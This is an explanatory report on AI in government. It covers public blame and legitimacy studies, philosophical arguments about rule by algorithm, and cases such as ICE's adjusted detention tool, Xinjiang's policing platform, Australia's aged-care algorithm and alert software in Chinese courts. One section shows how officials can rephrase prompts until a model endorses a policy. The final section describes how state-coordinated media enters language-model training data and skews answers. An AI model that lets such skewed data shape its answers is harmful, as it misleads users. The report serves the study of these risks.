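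Studies in China and the Netherlands found different effects of AI on how much people blame public bodies. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, surveyed 1,098 Chinese citizens, who blamed the authorities less for an administrative error if AI had made the decision or assisted with it. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, found that 2,483 people in the Netherlands held a public body just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by its staff.

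The experiments differed in the type of failure they described as well as in the political system, so either could explain the contrast. An error can be an honest mistake, while discrimination suggests that someone was treated unfairly because of who they are. Researchers would have to test the same scenario in both countries to tell how much the political system matters.

The Dutch respondents did, however, assign more responsibility when the public body had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside supplier had. A government could therefore shift some of the blame by buying the software, even if its officials still choose the supplier, set the system's task and act on its output.

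Holding someone responsible is also different from being angry with them. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* argues that people are less outraged when a company's algorithm discriminates than when a person does, because they see less prejudice behind the decision. They are also less likely to find the company legally liable. If the same holds for governments, citizens might say in a survey that a ministry is fully responsible and still be less inclined to protest.

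Explaining how the system works may not change whom people blame. Experiments have found that people trust an algorithm more when its decisions are explained. But Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that making an AI system explainable did not change how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. Considerations of fairness and harm did increase the blame on designers and users. People also want a human to answer for the decision. In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, an experiment with 978 participants in China, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that people considered it more legitimate for a human than for the AI system to account for an AI-supported welfare decision. An avatar that speaks in parliament to defend its own appointment, as Diella did, is unlikely to satisfy them.

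### Control of the news and repeated use

In most of these experiments, respondents get their information from researchers, who have no stake in the policy. A government that controls the news can promote its system for years and keep quiet about the drawbacks. Surveys in Russia and Kazakhstan hint at how much this could matter, though they measure support for introducing a digital system, not acceptance of its recommendations.

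*Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions* (Karpa and Rochlitz, 2024) reports a telephone survey of 2,462 Russians in October 2022. Respondents heard about a state platform that would make dealing with the bureaucracy easier and use citizens' data to hold people who "violate law and order" accountable. Approval was 70.1% when they heard only this description, and 45.9% when they also heard that the platform could identify and punish people for joining an unauthorised protest.

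People in democracies reacted in much the same way. In smaller online surveys, initial approval was 74.8% in Estonia, 66.7% in Turkey, 65.9% in Germany and 45.9% in the United States. Mentioning political repression lowered approval in all four countries, although the American drop was too small to rule out chance. Karpa and Rochlitz found no conclusive evidence that the type of regime affects approval.

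The effect was much weaker in Kazakhstan. Karpa and Rochlitz surveyed 3,124 people there in March 2025 for *Algorithmic Governance, Institutional Gaps and Political Control in Central Asia* and found that 78.1% approved of algorithmic governance. Mentioning political control lowered support by only about 6 points. Presenting the system as a remedy for corruption, as Rama did with Diella, raised support, but presenting it as a way to improve public health or security made no difference.

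The gap between the two Russian figures roughly measures how much support a government can gain by keeping one fact out of the news. It is probably an underestimate, because some Russians already knew or suspected how the state might use such a platform, and others may have been afraid to object once the interviewer mentioned protests. Russians who got their information mainly from state-controlled media were also more likely to approve. The coverage may not have persuaded them, since people who already support the government may prefer its channels. However, Karpa and Rochlitz cite research from China in which positive coverage in state media increased support for digital surveillance.

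Survey experiments also can't show what happens when a government cites AI every week. The British survey on tax, welfare and bail took people a median of six and a half minutes. Over several years, citizens might get used to AI advice and stop questioning it, especially if services improve. They might also remember each recommendation that turned out badly, or notice that the advice always matches what the minister wants. Opposition parties and journalists in a democracy would point this out, as Albania's opposition did when it took Diella's title to court, but people in an autocracy might have to notice it themselves.

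A city could test whether people accept a decision more readily when told that AI recommended it. For a year, it could mention the AI recommendation in a random half of its letters refusing, say, housing benefit, as long as AI had advised on all of those cases. It could then compare how many people in each half appealed. Appealing takes effort and affects real money, so appeal rates would be better evidence of acceptance than ratings on a five-point scale. The test would be harder to interpret under a regime that punishes complaints, because people who don't appeal may be afraid to.

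## Whether better advice from a machine would give a government the right to act on it

Even if people accept a decision made on AI advice, the government may not have had the right to make it. Whether it had that right is a question of normative legitimacy. One way to approach the question is to assume that the AI's advice is better informed than officials' own judgment. If the government would still lack the right to act on that advice, better technology can't solve the problem.

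Suppose a health ministry uses an AI system to forecast deaths. Independent auditors have checked ten years of its forecasts and found them much more accurate than those of the ministry's planners. The system now predicts that closing a small town's hospital and moving its staff to a larger one, forty minutes away, would save 30 lives a year across the region. Although not even the system's developers can explain how it reached that number, the minister closes the hospital.

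### Danaher's argument

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses the word "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do. Officials may still have the last word, so the ministry's arrangement counts. He modelled his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. Estlund set out a case for epistocracy in order to resist it:

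1. Some results are better than others, whatever procedure produced them, and we should judge the legitimacy of a procedure by whether it achieves them.
2. In any society, some people know more than others about what those results are.
3. If so, a procedure is more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore, giving authority to a knowledgeable elite makes legitimate decisions more likely.

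If an AI system knows more than any elite, the same steps favour handing decisions to the AI. Estlund's objection is that a government must justify its power with reasons that the people under it can understand and accept. Danaher turns this into an argument about algorithms:

1. A legitimate procedure for making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for people to do either.
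3. Therefore, growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher thinks both procedure and results matter. Judging a process only by its results could justify mistreating witnesses if it led to more accurate verdicts, but ignoring results could justify a respectful process that was bound to end badly. He therefore counts accuracy as a benefit and accepts that algorithms might also treat people more fairly than biased officials do.

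The argument depends on how much people need to understand. Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns goods to wherever there is space on the shelves. The workers know that this saves space and time, but they can't find anything without the software. He thinks this rough understanding is not enough when a state coerces people. Citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind a decision, though they don't need every technical detail. The town's residents know only that the system is usually right, so they are in much the same position as the warehouse workers.

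Human review may not help. Danaher points out that reviewers can't check reasoning that nobody understands. If only specialists can understand it, citizens and courts have to take the specialists' word for it, which replaces algocracy (rule by algorithm) with epistocracy (rule by experts).

Danaher also considers giving every citizen a personal AI assistant to explain the government's algorithms. Chatbots have made this far more practical than it was in 2016, and a resident can now ask one to summarise a ministry's report. But his worry that citizens would depend on whoever built the assistant still applies, especially if the government can influence the assistant. An assistant also can't reliably explain a forecast that the system's own developers don't understand.

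### Human decisions are opaque too

A critic can agree with Danaher that many algorithms are opaque but reply that officials are too. In a 2010 review of research on judges, Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Ludwig Sporer found that the reasons judges give for their sentences do not reliably show what influenced them. In one study of bail, judges said they had considered the defendant's ties to the community, but they mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. People also accept the judgement of experienced professionals who can't put all their skill into words. If a judge may rely on a hunch that has usually proved right, it is hard to see why a minister may not rely on a forecast with a better record.

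This reply could be aimed at either of Danaher's premises. In one version, a procedure can be legitimate even if people can't understand it. Understanding makes a decision more legitimate, but large enough gains in accuracy can outweigh the lack of it. A government that used opaque advice would then have to justify the loss of understanding, and sometimes it could. Danaher comes close to this view himself when he concludes that society may have to accept less understanding in return for better results, as long as it is sure it can live with the trade.

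The other version denies that algorithms leave people with less understanding than they had before. Most voters never learn how their government reaches its decisions, because learning takes time and one vote is unlikely to change anything. If officials also misreport their reasons, people may have little understanding to lose.

This version is less convincing, because other people can test a stated reason even when it wasn't the official's real motive. If a planner writes that the hospital delivers too few babies for its midwives to keep up their skills, the town can count the births and dispute the claim. If the planner offers only a forecast of 30 lives, the town has nothing comparable to dispute. Voters who never read the planner's report can still benefit when a journalist or an opposition politician reads it.

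Publishing the model's code would not close this gap. A poor town may be unable to pay anyone to analyse it, so the people with the most at stake could be the least able to object.

### The case for an AI technocracy

A technocracy gives technical experts the power to choose policies. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) examines a version in which AI replaces the experts while people still choose society's goals. He argues from three premises: (1) a society should first settle its basic values through politics and judge policies by them; (2) governments should adopt the policies that best serve those values; and (3) AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies in some areas of science, engineering and economics.

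Sætra did not believe that the AI of 2020 could do this, so he sets the technical doubts aside by imagining a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give the box goals and limits, and it returns policies that work better than those of human experts. Tests have found no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. He then considers five objections to letting such a system make policy.

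| Objection | Sætra's answer |
|---|---|
| People need to take part in politics to be satisfied | Few people take much part now, and everyone could still debate society's basic values |
| People won't consider a government legitimate if they have no part in it | They could choose the goals and help design the algorithms |
| Computers should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing | AI already does so in bail, lending and driving, and what matters is that someone is responsible |
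| AI is not transparent, so people can't fully control it | Politicians often can't follow their experts' reasoning either, and people can judge policies by their results |
| It is unclear who is responsible for an AI's decisions | The law could hold the producers responsible, or a human council could oversee the system |

The objection about participation concerns whether people will consider government by AI legitimate. Even if everyone came to accept it, the question of whether it had the right to govern would remain. Sætra's answer is relevant to both questions, because helping to choose the goals would give people a real say. He cites WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design the algorithm for a food donation service. The service became more efficient, and people considered its results fairer.

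Goals would be much harder to separate from methods in a national health system. Parliament could tell the AI to save as many lives as possible. But the system would also need instructions on whether the death of an 85-year-old counts as much as that of a 30-year-old, how much risk from a longer ambulance ride is acceptable for a woman in labour, and whether it matters that closing a hospital would cost a town its largest employer. Some of these questions would come up only when the system compared particular hospitals. Sætra accepts that technical choices are also political, which is why he wants people to control the direction of policy. But each of these choices that people make leaves less for the AI to decide.

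Sætra's answer on transparency doesn't fully meet Danaher's concern, which is whether people can understand the decision. Sætra argues that a decision is transparent by definition if nothing about it is hidden. By that standard, the ministry could make its forecast transparent by publishing the model and its data, but people might still not understand the decision.

Sætra calls his defence shallow partly because it leaves out bias, discrimination and liberty. It also requires that people control the goals, that a body of people supervise the system, and that there be a backup if it fails. He notes that the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted many models trained on data from normal times. These safeguards matter because real AI, unlike the magical box, comes from companies with their own values and a desire for profit. A backup would be difficult in the hospital case, since reopening the building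 and hiring new staff could take years.

### From expertise to authority

Even if the forecast is correct and the safeguards are in place, someone could still ask why knowing the best policy gives anyone the right to impose it. Estlund calls the step from superior knowledge to rightful power the "expert/boss fallacy", as Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. A dentist may know that her patient should give up sugar, but that doesn't entitle her to remove it from his kitchen. The philosopher Daniel Viehoff also rejects the claim that expertise brings political authority, and his argument doesn't depend on doubting the experts' knowledge. If Estlund and Viehoff are right, ten more years of accurate forecasts would give the ministry a better adviser but no more right to rule.

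Joseph Raz's account of authority is more favourable to the machine. For Raz, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. They don't have to understand its reasoning, so a good record could be enough to make it legitimate. But Raz limits this to cases where people can judge that record for themselves. Independent auditors make this possible for the health ministry. Rost warns that an AI far more capable than the people it governed would threaten their ability to make that judgement.

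Other philosophers ask how the government treats the people it rules. Thomas Christiano thinks institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Residents of the small town may suspect that the system gave them less weight than city dwellers, and they can't tell from an unexplained number whether it did. Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in their lives arbitrarily, even if that person never uses it. So he would want residents to have an effective way to contest the closure, however kind or well informed the minister is.

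Rost is concerned with a future superintelligence that has a limited role in government. He argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and that some of their safeguards would fail together if this stopped being true. The hospital forecast is a less extreme case. The minister and the townspeople are all human, so parliament, the courts and the press can still question the minister even if they can't question the model.

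Governments can also reply that they only took advice. *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts* considers this defence for politicians who rely on specialists in ethics. This reliance could give the specialists more influence than other citizens have, but the defence is that decisions remain legitimate as long as the advice isn't binding. This is plausible if a minister weighs the advice and could realistically reject it. It is weaker in a system like the UAE's, where the government assesses ministers partly on how quickly they adopt AI.

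The limits of expertise are clearest on questions of value. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, if AI could share out society's benefits and risks better than people can, and everyone affected had good reason to accept the results, it would be hard to justify not using it. The second condition is demanding because residents could believe the forecast of 30 lives and still reasonably reject the closure, thinking the system should have given more weight to emergency care close to home.

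### Why the ministry owes an explanation

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that a government must justify what it uses power for, how it uses it, and who is using it. These questions resemble output, throughput and input legitimacy, but Lazar is asking whether power is rightful, not whether people accept it. If closing a hospital saves lives, that justifies what the ministry used its power for, but it doesn't show that the minister followed proper rules or had the authority to close it.

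Lazar concludes that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether officials are using power properly and have the right to use it. He imagines a town that lets a computer secretly choose 100 residents as litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. A constable who orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish can't prove that the order carries any authority. Lazar thinks the constables have no authority, because authority depends partly on people being able to recognise it.

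On this view, the ministry owes every citizen an explanation, including those who live nowhere near the hospital. Citizens share the right to decide who governs them and how, so an improper closure wrongs all of them, even if it saves lives.

Lazar wants governments to disclose the rules they applied, the data they used, who was responsible and who authorised them. They should also show whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result. This explanation doesn't have to describe the model's inner workings, but it can still expose serious faults. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits, and a lawsuit revealed that it had averaged their incomes under a rule it should not have applied.

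One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine has advantages that government often lacks. Researchers can test the drug in trials, and patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, who also want them to recover.

The hospital forecast has only some of these advantages. Once the hospital has closed, nobody can observe how many people would have died if it had stayed open. A ministry that planned to close 40 hospitals could do so in random order over several years and compare the results with the forecasts. But this would test only the forecasts, and the town would still have reason to ask whether a wish to save money had influenced the goals the ministry gave the system.

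### The hospital and the false recommendation

Danaher would probably consider the closure less legitimate than one that residents could understand and challenge, though he might accept the reduced legitimacy to save 30 lives a year. Critics who stress how opaque human decisions are would find it at least as legitimate as a closure based on a planner's hunch, since the auditors have confirmed that the system is more accurate. Sætra could support it if citizens or their representatives had set the goals and a group of people supervised the system. Lazar would withhold approval until the ministry explained how it used the forecast and who authorised the closure.

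Estlund's distinction between expert and boss suggests that the forecast makes the minister's decision wiser without adding to her right to make it. If she belongs to an elected government and the law allows her to close hospitals, she may have had the right to close this one on the planners' weaker advice. An unelected government can't gain that right from the forecast either, unless good results are enough to make its power rightful.

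Now suppose the minister lied. Either the system had recommended keeping the hospital open, or her staff had changed its instructions until it recommended closure. Danaher could object that residents now misunderstand the procedure and are also shut out of it. The critics who rely on accuracy would lose their whole case, because the auditors did not test the system that produced this answer. For Sætra, the minister has taken the choice of goals away from the public. Estlund could say that even an honest recommendation would have given her no extra right to act, so a fake one gives her none. Lazar compares authorising power to giving consent, which is of doubtful value when people don't know what they are agreeing to.

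These are reasons to condemn the lie, though the closure could still save lives. If it did, someone who judged governments purely by results might even excuse the minister. But that defence would work only once the results were known, because her lie removed the evidence that made the closure look likely to succeed.

The more willing people are to accept unexplained advice, the easier this kind of lie becomes. A minister can invent a forecast just by making up a number, whereas a planner who invents a reason for closing the hospital has to make it fit the number of births, the staff rota and the ambulance times, all of which the town can check.

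## How a recommendation can be settled in advance and made hard to refuse

A minister who wants to close a hospital can often get the answer she wants from an AI system by choosing what to ask, what the system should aim for and which results to publish. She doesn't have to invent a forecast or tamper with the system. If her officials then have to follow the recommendation, or face consequences for rejecting it, nobody in the ministry is in a good position to correct it.

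### Choices that decide the answer

If the ministry asks which of three hospitals should close, the system can't answer that all three should stay open. The recommendation also depends on the goal the system is given. It may recommend closing the small town's hospital if told to save the most lives on a fixed budget, but keeping it if told to keep everybody within half an hour of an emergency ward. The choice of data can favour closure too. Many people stayed away from hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a small hospital looks less needed if the ministry uses figures from those years.

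Officials can still settle the result after an AI system has produced its ratings, by choosing the cut-off. Suppose the system rates four hospitals at 52, 58, 61 and 63 out of 100, and the ministry closes every hospital below the cut-off. A cut-off of 55 closes one hospital, 60 closes two and 62 closes three. An official who sees the ratings before setting the cut-off is therefore choosing which towns lose their hospital.

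When a policy has several goals, someone must also decide how much each one counts. Suppose a government compares two economic plans. Plan A scores 8 for growth and 3 for equality, and plan B scores 5 and 7. If growth has a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, and equality has the rest, the totals are:

- Plan A: 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*
- Plan B: 5*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 2*w*

Plan A wins if 3 + 5*w* is greater than 7 − 2*w*, which is true when *w* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. With equal weights, plan B wins by 6 to 5.5. If an official raises the weight on growth from 0.5 to 0.6, plan A wins by 6 to 5.8. The plans and the data are the same, and few readers would notice the change in a technical appendix. Small changes to the scores matter too. If an analyst gives plan A a 4 for equality instead of a 3, it wins at any growth weight above 0.5.

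Somebody has to choose the weights for growth and equality, so choosing them is not manipulation in itself. The government could report that plan A is better only if growth counts at least a third more than equality, and let parliament debate whether growth should count that much more. If it announces only that "AI recommends plan A", it presents its own political choice as a finding by the AI.

When an official asks a language model which plan is better, the answer depends on how the model weighs growth against equality, but those weights may not be written down anywhere. The official can shift them by mentioning in the request that the country badly needs jobs.

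### Asking until the model agrees

An official can also ask the question in several ways and publish only the answer that suits the policy. If each of *k* versions has an independent chance *p* of producing the wanted answer, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a model supports a policy only one time in five. An official who asks it five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one supporting answer, and one who asks ten times has an 89% chance. After ten attempts, the official could truthfully publish the question and one full supporting answer, and still mislead people by leaving out the other nine answers.

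Real attempts aren't independent, because the same model answers every version of the question. If it always gave the same answer, ten attempts would be no better than one. But an official can learn from each failure and change the terms, the language or the model. Since rival political terms can reverse a model's answer, an official who tries several wordings on a contested policy has a realistic chance of getting the recommendation they want.

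Selection like this makes an endorsement almost useless as evidence. Suppose a model endorses good policies 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. If the official asks once, an endorsement is four times as likely for a good policy as for a bad one. If the official asks ten times independently and needs only one endorsement, a good policy is almost certain to get it, but a bad one still has an 89% chance. The published endorsement is then only about 1.1 times as likely for a good policy as for a bad one. Readers therefore need to know how many times the official asked, as well as what the model answered.

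There seems to be no public evidence that a government has justified a policy in this way with a language model. The practice would be hard to detect from outside, since the rejected answers might exist only in an official's chat history. The documented cases of governments adjusting a system's recommendations involve much simpler software.

### The American detention tool

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports immigrants, uses a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whom to detain while their cases continue. The program follows rules that people wrote. It scores facts such as a criminal offence, uses thresholds to sort people by their risk of fleeing and their danger to the public, and makes a recommendation based on the result.

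*Velesaca v. Decker* (Hellerstein, 2020), a federal judge's ruling on detention in New York, describes the claims of immigrants who sued ICE. ICE's tool could originally recommend release without payment, release on bond (a payment meant to ensure that the person returns for hearings), detention, or referral to a supervisor. The immigrants said that ICE removed the bond option in 2015 and the release option in mid-2017.

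The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, admitted removing the release option and said it did so to align the agency's work with President Trump's executive order on border security and immigration, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* reports that ICE maintained the tool could still give advice on bond. However, records from the New York office suggest that the tool had stopped recommending bond around 2015.

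In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman compared officers' decisions before and after the tool stopped recommending release. Releases fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. This is fairly convincing evidence that the tool affected decisions, because the change was sudden and the people ICE arrested are unlikely to have become much more dangerous at the same time. The evidence would be weaker if managers had also told officers to detain more people then. Officers still released some people after the change, so the tool influenced their decisions but didn't fully determine them.

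The New York figures suggest that the earlier change may have mattered more there. The New York Civil Liberties Union (2020) published them in a declaration that Hausman wrote for the lawsuit.

| Year | Final decisions in New York | Share detained |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 (after 7 January) | 5,159 | 60% |
| 2014 | 3,920 | 60% |
| 2015 | 1,926 | 92% |
| 2016 | 1,524 | 94% |
| 2017 | 2,969 | 97% |
| 2018 | 3,288 | 99% |
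| 2019 (before 30 September) | 1,647 | 98% |

Most of the increase came in 2015, two years before Trump took office. The number of cases also halved that year, so ICE may have started arresting different people, and we can't tell from the yearly totals how much of the increase came from the software.

Figures for low-risk people are harder to explain that way. Before 6 June 2017, the New York office offered release or bond to 47% of the 874 people the tool rated low for both flight risk and danger. After that date, it did so for only 4% of 322 people with the same ratings. The tool still rated people as low risk, but it could no longer recommend releasing them.

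ICE denied having a policy of refusing release. It argued that a supervisor made the final decision in each case, and that most of the people it arrested had a conviction or faced criminal charges. Hellerstein replied that the agency had not shown an abrupt change in the kind of people it arrested, and found it likely that the policy existed.

ICE had also changed the scoring itself. For *Manipulating Risk* (2020), Evans and Koulish obtained three successive sets of the tool's scoring rules by suing the government under the Freedom of Information Act. The rules date from July 2012 to October 2016, before the Trump administration. Over that period, ICE changed the scores for certain crimes and the thresholds between risk levels, so that people it would once have rated low risk now counted as moderate risk. The changes reduced how often supervisors overrode the tool.

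A low override rate can therefore be misleading. Officials may rarely override a tool because they trust its advice, or because someone has adjusted the tool to recommend what they already planned to do. In the second case, the recommendation adds no information but makes the decision look like a neutral measurement of risk.

### The Xinjiang policing platform

Chinese authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in the north-western region of Xinjiang. Software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform helped choose whom officials there would investigate. It combined information about residents and sent local authorities lists of people flagged as suspicious. Some of its bulletins from June 2017 are among the leaked government documents known as the China Cables.

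*China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019), an English translation published by the Tunisian news site Inkyfada, reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang between 19 and 25 June 2017. Local officials then carried out "verification" and detained about two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training", the government's term for internment camps, and placing another 706 in criminal detention.

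At least one of the platform's criteria was very simple. *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2019) lists at least 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account three or more times since September 2015. The platform could find them without machine learning, by counting how often this happened and applying a cut-off. Other parts of the platform may have been more sophisticated, but the bulletins don't establish that.

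Officials did check the names, and the bulletins don't show how many of the same people they would have detained without the platform. But the platform had already determined whom they would look at and what made those people suspicious. An official deciding whether a person with several closed accounts was dangerous was no longer asking whether closing an account is suspicious.

Local officials also knew that their superiors were watching the results. Bulletin 14 quotes an instruction for the regional government to send data to the prefectures and track the outcomes throughout the process. An official who cleared most of the people on a list would therefore have been easy to notice, and being noticed could be dangerous during a campaign of mass detention.

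The authorities kept these bulletins confidential, so they were using the platform's lists to direct officials rather than to persuade the public. The American tool did some of both, because ICE could change its officers' recommendations and also cite a risk assessment when people challenged its decisions.

### Whether officials trust machines too much

Automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, is a common explanation for why officials follow computer advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested it in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. If participants had this bias, the first group should have followed the prediction more often than the second.

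The first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, found no automation bias. In the third, which tested 1,345 civil servants, only 4.8% followed the algorithm, compared with 8.6% who followed the human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the third experiment soon after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so the civil servants may have been unusually wary of algorithms.

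The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits what one already believes. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to an often negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no clear difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, so the evidence for it is mixed. If it does occur in real offices, letting officials override a biased tool won't reliably correct the bias, because they would be most likely to reject advice that goes against their own prejudices.

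These experiments asked for a single judgement about an imaginary case, and participants faced no consequences for disagreeing. Someone who reads a thousand recommendations a month might stop checking them. A real official may also have good reasons to follow advice she doesn't believe. Hausman points out that ICE officers answer to their supervisors, whereas independent judges decide on bail in criminal cases. After the release option disappeared, supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release. An officer who disagreed with the tool could expect to be overruled, so she had little reason to object. Her compliance would look like automation bias in the statistics even if she didn't trust the software.

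### Australia's aged-care tool

Australia went further and removed the override. Since November 2025, its Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much government funding older people receive for care at home. According to HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, a trained assessor records the person's health, mobility and circumstances, and an algorithm assigns a funding level. The assessor can't change it, even when it contradicts her clinical judgement. The health department had said in early guidance that assessors would be able to override the result.

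The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that, according to evidence to a Senate inquiry, the government decided to remove this power before the 2024–25 budget. The restriction is partly legal. According to emails in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), an official called a delegate formally decides each person's level but must use the method that the aged-care rules prescribe. Adding a button that let assessors change the result would not be enough, because the rules would also have to allow them to use it.

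Sam Rae, the aged care minister, defends the tool as a way to treat people equally. In the department's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026), he stressed that a human always does the assessment and a delegate signs off on the result. In his account, the software only applies the same rules to everybody. AAP's *Minister backs aged-care automation likened to robodebt* reports that the old system wrongly allocated more than A$4 billion. If assessors could change the result, two people with the same needs might get different amounts because one assessor was more generous or one family argued better.

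That is a serious argument for limiting overrides. But in Rae's description, the assessor supplies the facts and the delegate signs, and neither can act on a belief that the formula is wrong for a particular person. The people who wrote the formula have more influence over the result than either official. The same rules can also treat people unequally if they leave out something important.

It isn't clear how thoroughly anyone tested the formula. An outside organisation examined the data used to train the algorithm before its launch, but no outside expert audited the results, according to the Busselton-Dunsborough Times article *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*. The mention of training suggests that developers fitted at least part of the formula to data, but once the formula is in the rules, it works the same way for every applicant until the government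 changes it.

Requests for review have risen sharply. Rae counted about 800 by late March 2026. HelloCare reported 989 by mid-June, compared with 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year, and AAP soon reported more than 1,000. A request doesn't prove an error. Press coverage may have encouraged more people to apply, and assessors who could once correct a result themselves can no longer do so, so the applicant has to request a review. It would be more useful to know what share of all assessments people challenged and what share of those challenges succeeded.

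The government has begun to give way. It will spend A$18.1 million reviewing and refining the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*. Rae also ordered a three-month review of how the tool decides who gets help first. In the department's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), he denied that the government had introduced the tool to save money.

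Opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore the override. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the bill had passed the Senate by 2 July 2026, with the governing Labor Party voting against it. It still needed to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. Rae instead promised his own form of human oversight. In *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, Liao describes a new way to escalate disputed results that is still not a full override.

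Nothing in this record suggests that ministers rigged the formula to reach a result they wanted. But a government that wanted to cut spending with such a tool could do so by changing a threshold, and officials who noticed the effects would have no power to correct them.

### AI advice in Chinese courts

Chinese judges can formally reject their software's advice, though some reportedly have to explain why first. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China AI Justice Atlas*, courts use programs such as the 206 System to analyse facts, check evidence and propose a range of sentences. Chen reports in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, has claimed that AI plays a role in every verdict. That role could be anything from sorting files to suggesting the sentence.

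*Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026), a University of Cologne blog post, describes software that issues an alert when a judge's draft departs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, and sometimes proposes a correction. Judges must justify the departure to the court's leaders before they can go ahead. Court authorities, and not always the law, define which cases count as similar, so whoever controls that definition can influence the outcome before the judge has written anything. One program drafts whole judgments, and judges at one court in Jiangsu province called it "multiple-choice justice" because it left them little room to add their own views.

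In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidelines requiring that judges, not AI, always make the rulings, according to China Daily's *AI assistance to boost efficiency of judicial sector*. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reports that the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must stay "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

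These statements are consistent with the reports about alerts. A judge can make every ruling and bear full responsibility for it while her superiors use software to monitor her. The 2022 guidelines allow for this, since they permit AI results as supplementary references in "judicial supervision and management".

Such alerts could help courts give similar sentences for similar crimes, and could expose a judge who had taken a bribe. Appeal courts also expect judges to give reasons, but an appeal normally happens in the open, after the judgment, and at a party's request. An alert goes to the judge's own superiors before the judge has ruled, and the parties may never learn about it. It is unclear how often judges receive alerts or change their drafts because of them.

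Even a modest burden could change many decisions. Suppose a judge is willing to spend an hour to avoid a wrong judgment, and explaining a departure from the software's recommendation takes her 36 minutes. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that the software is wrong and her own draft is right, departing is worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 60 = 24 minutes to her on average, which is less than the 36 minutes the explanation takes. She will depart only if she is more than 80% sure that the software is wrong. Without the extra work, she would depart whenever she was more than 50% sure. A risk to her career would raise the threshold further. She would still make every ruling herself, as the Supreme People's Court requires, but she would sign some judgments that she believed were probably wrong.

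## How state-controlled media enters a model's training data

ICE and the Chinese courts control the software their officials use. A government that controls most of what people publish in its national language can also influence a foreign company's model, even if it has no power to regulate that model. A minister could then ask an American chatbot in that language about a policy, receive a favourable answer, and truthfully say it came from a foreign system that the government did not build or modify.

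Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this route for China and then looked for the same pattern in 37 other countries. The journal Nature published their work in May 2026. They concentrated on state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected, whoever publishes it. The route runs as follows:

1. China's central authorities send newspapers a script, and both party and commercial papers publish articles based on it.
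2. Other websites copy passages from those articles or repeat their stock phrases, while censors remove criticism.
3. Common Crawl, a project that regularly copies a large sample of the public web, saves the pages.
4. AI developers filter that archive and train models on it, so the models learn the official phrases along with everything else.
5. When a user asks about a Chinese leader in Chinese, the model relies more on what it learned from Chinese text, and its answer comes out more favourable than it would in English.

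The team ran six studies, each of which tests a part of this route.

### How much of the text comes from the state

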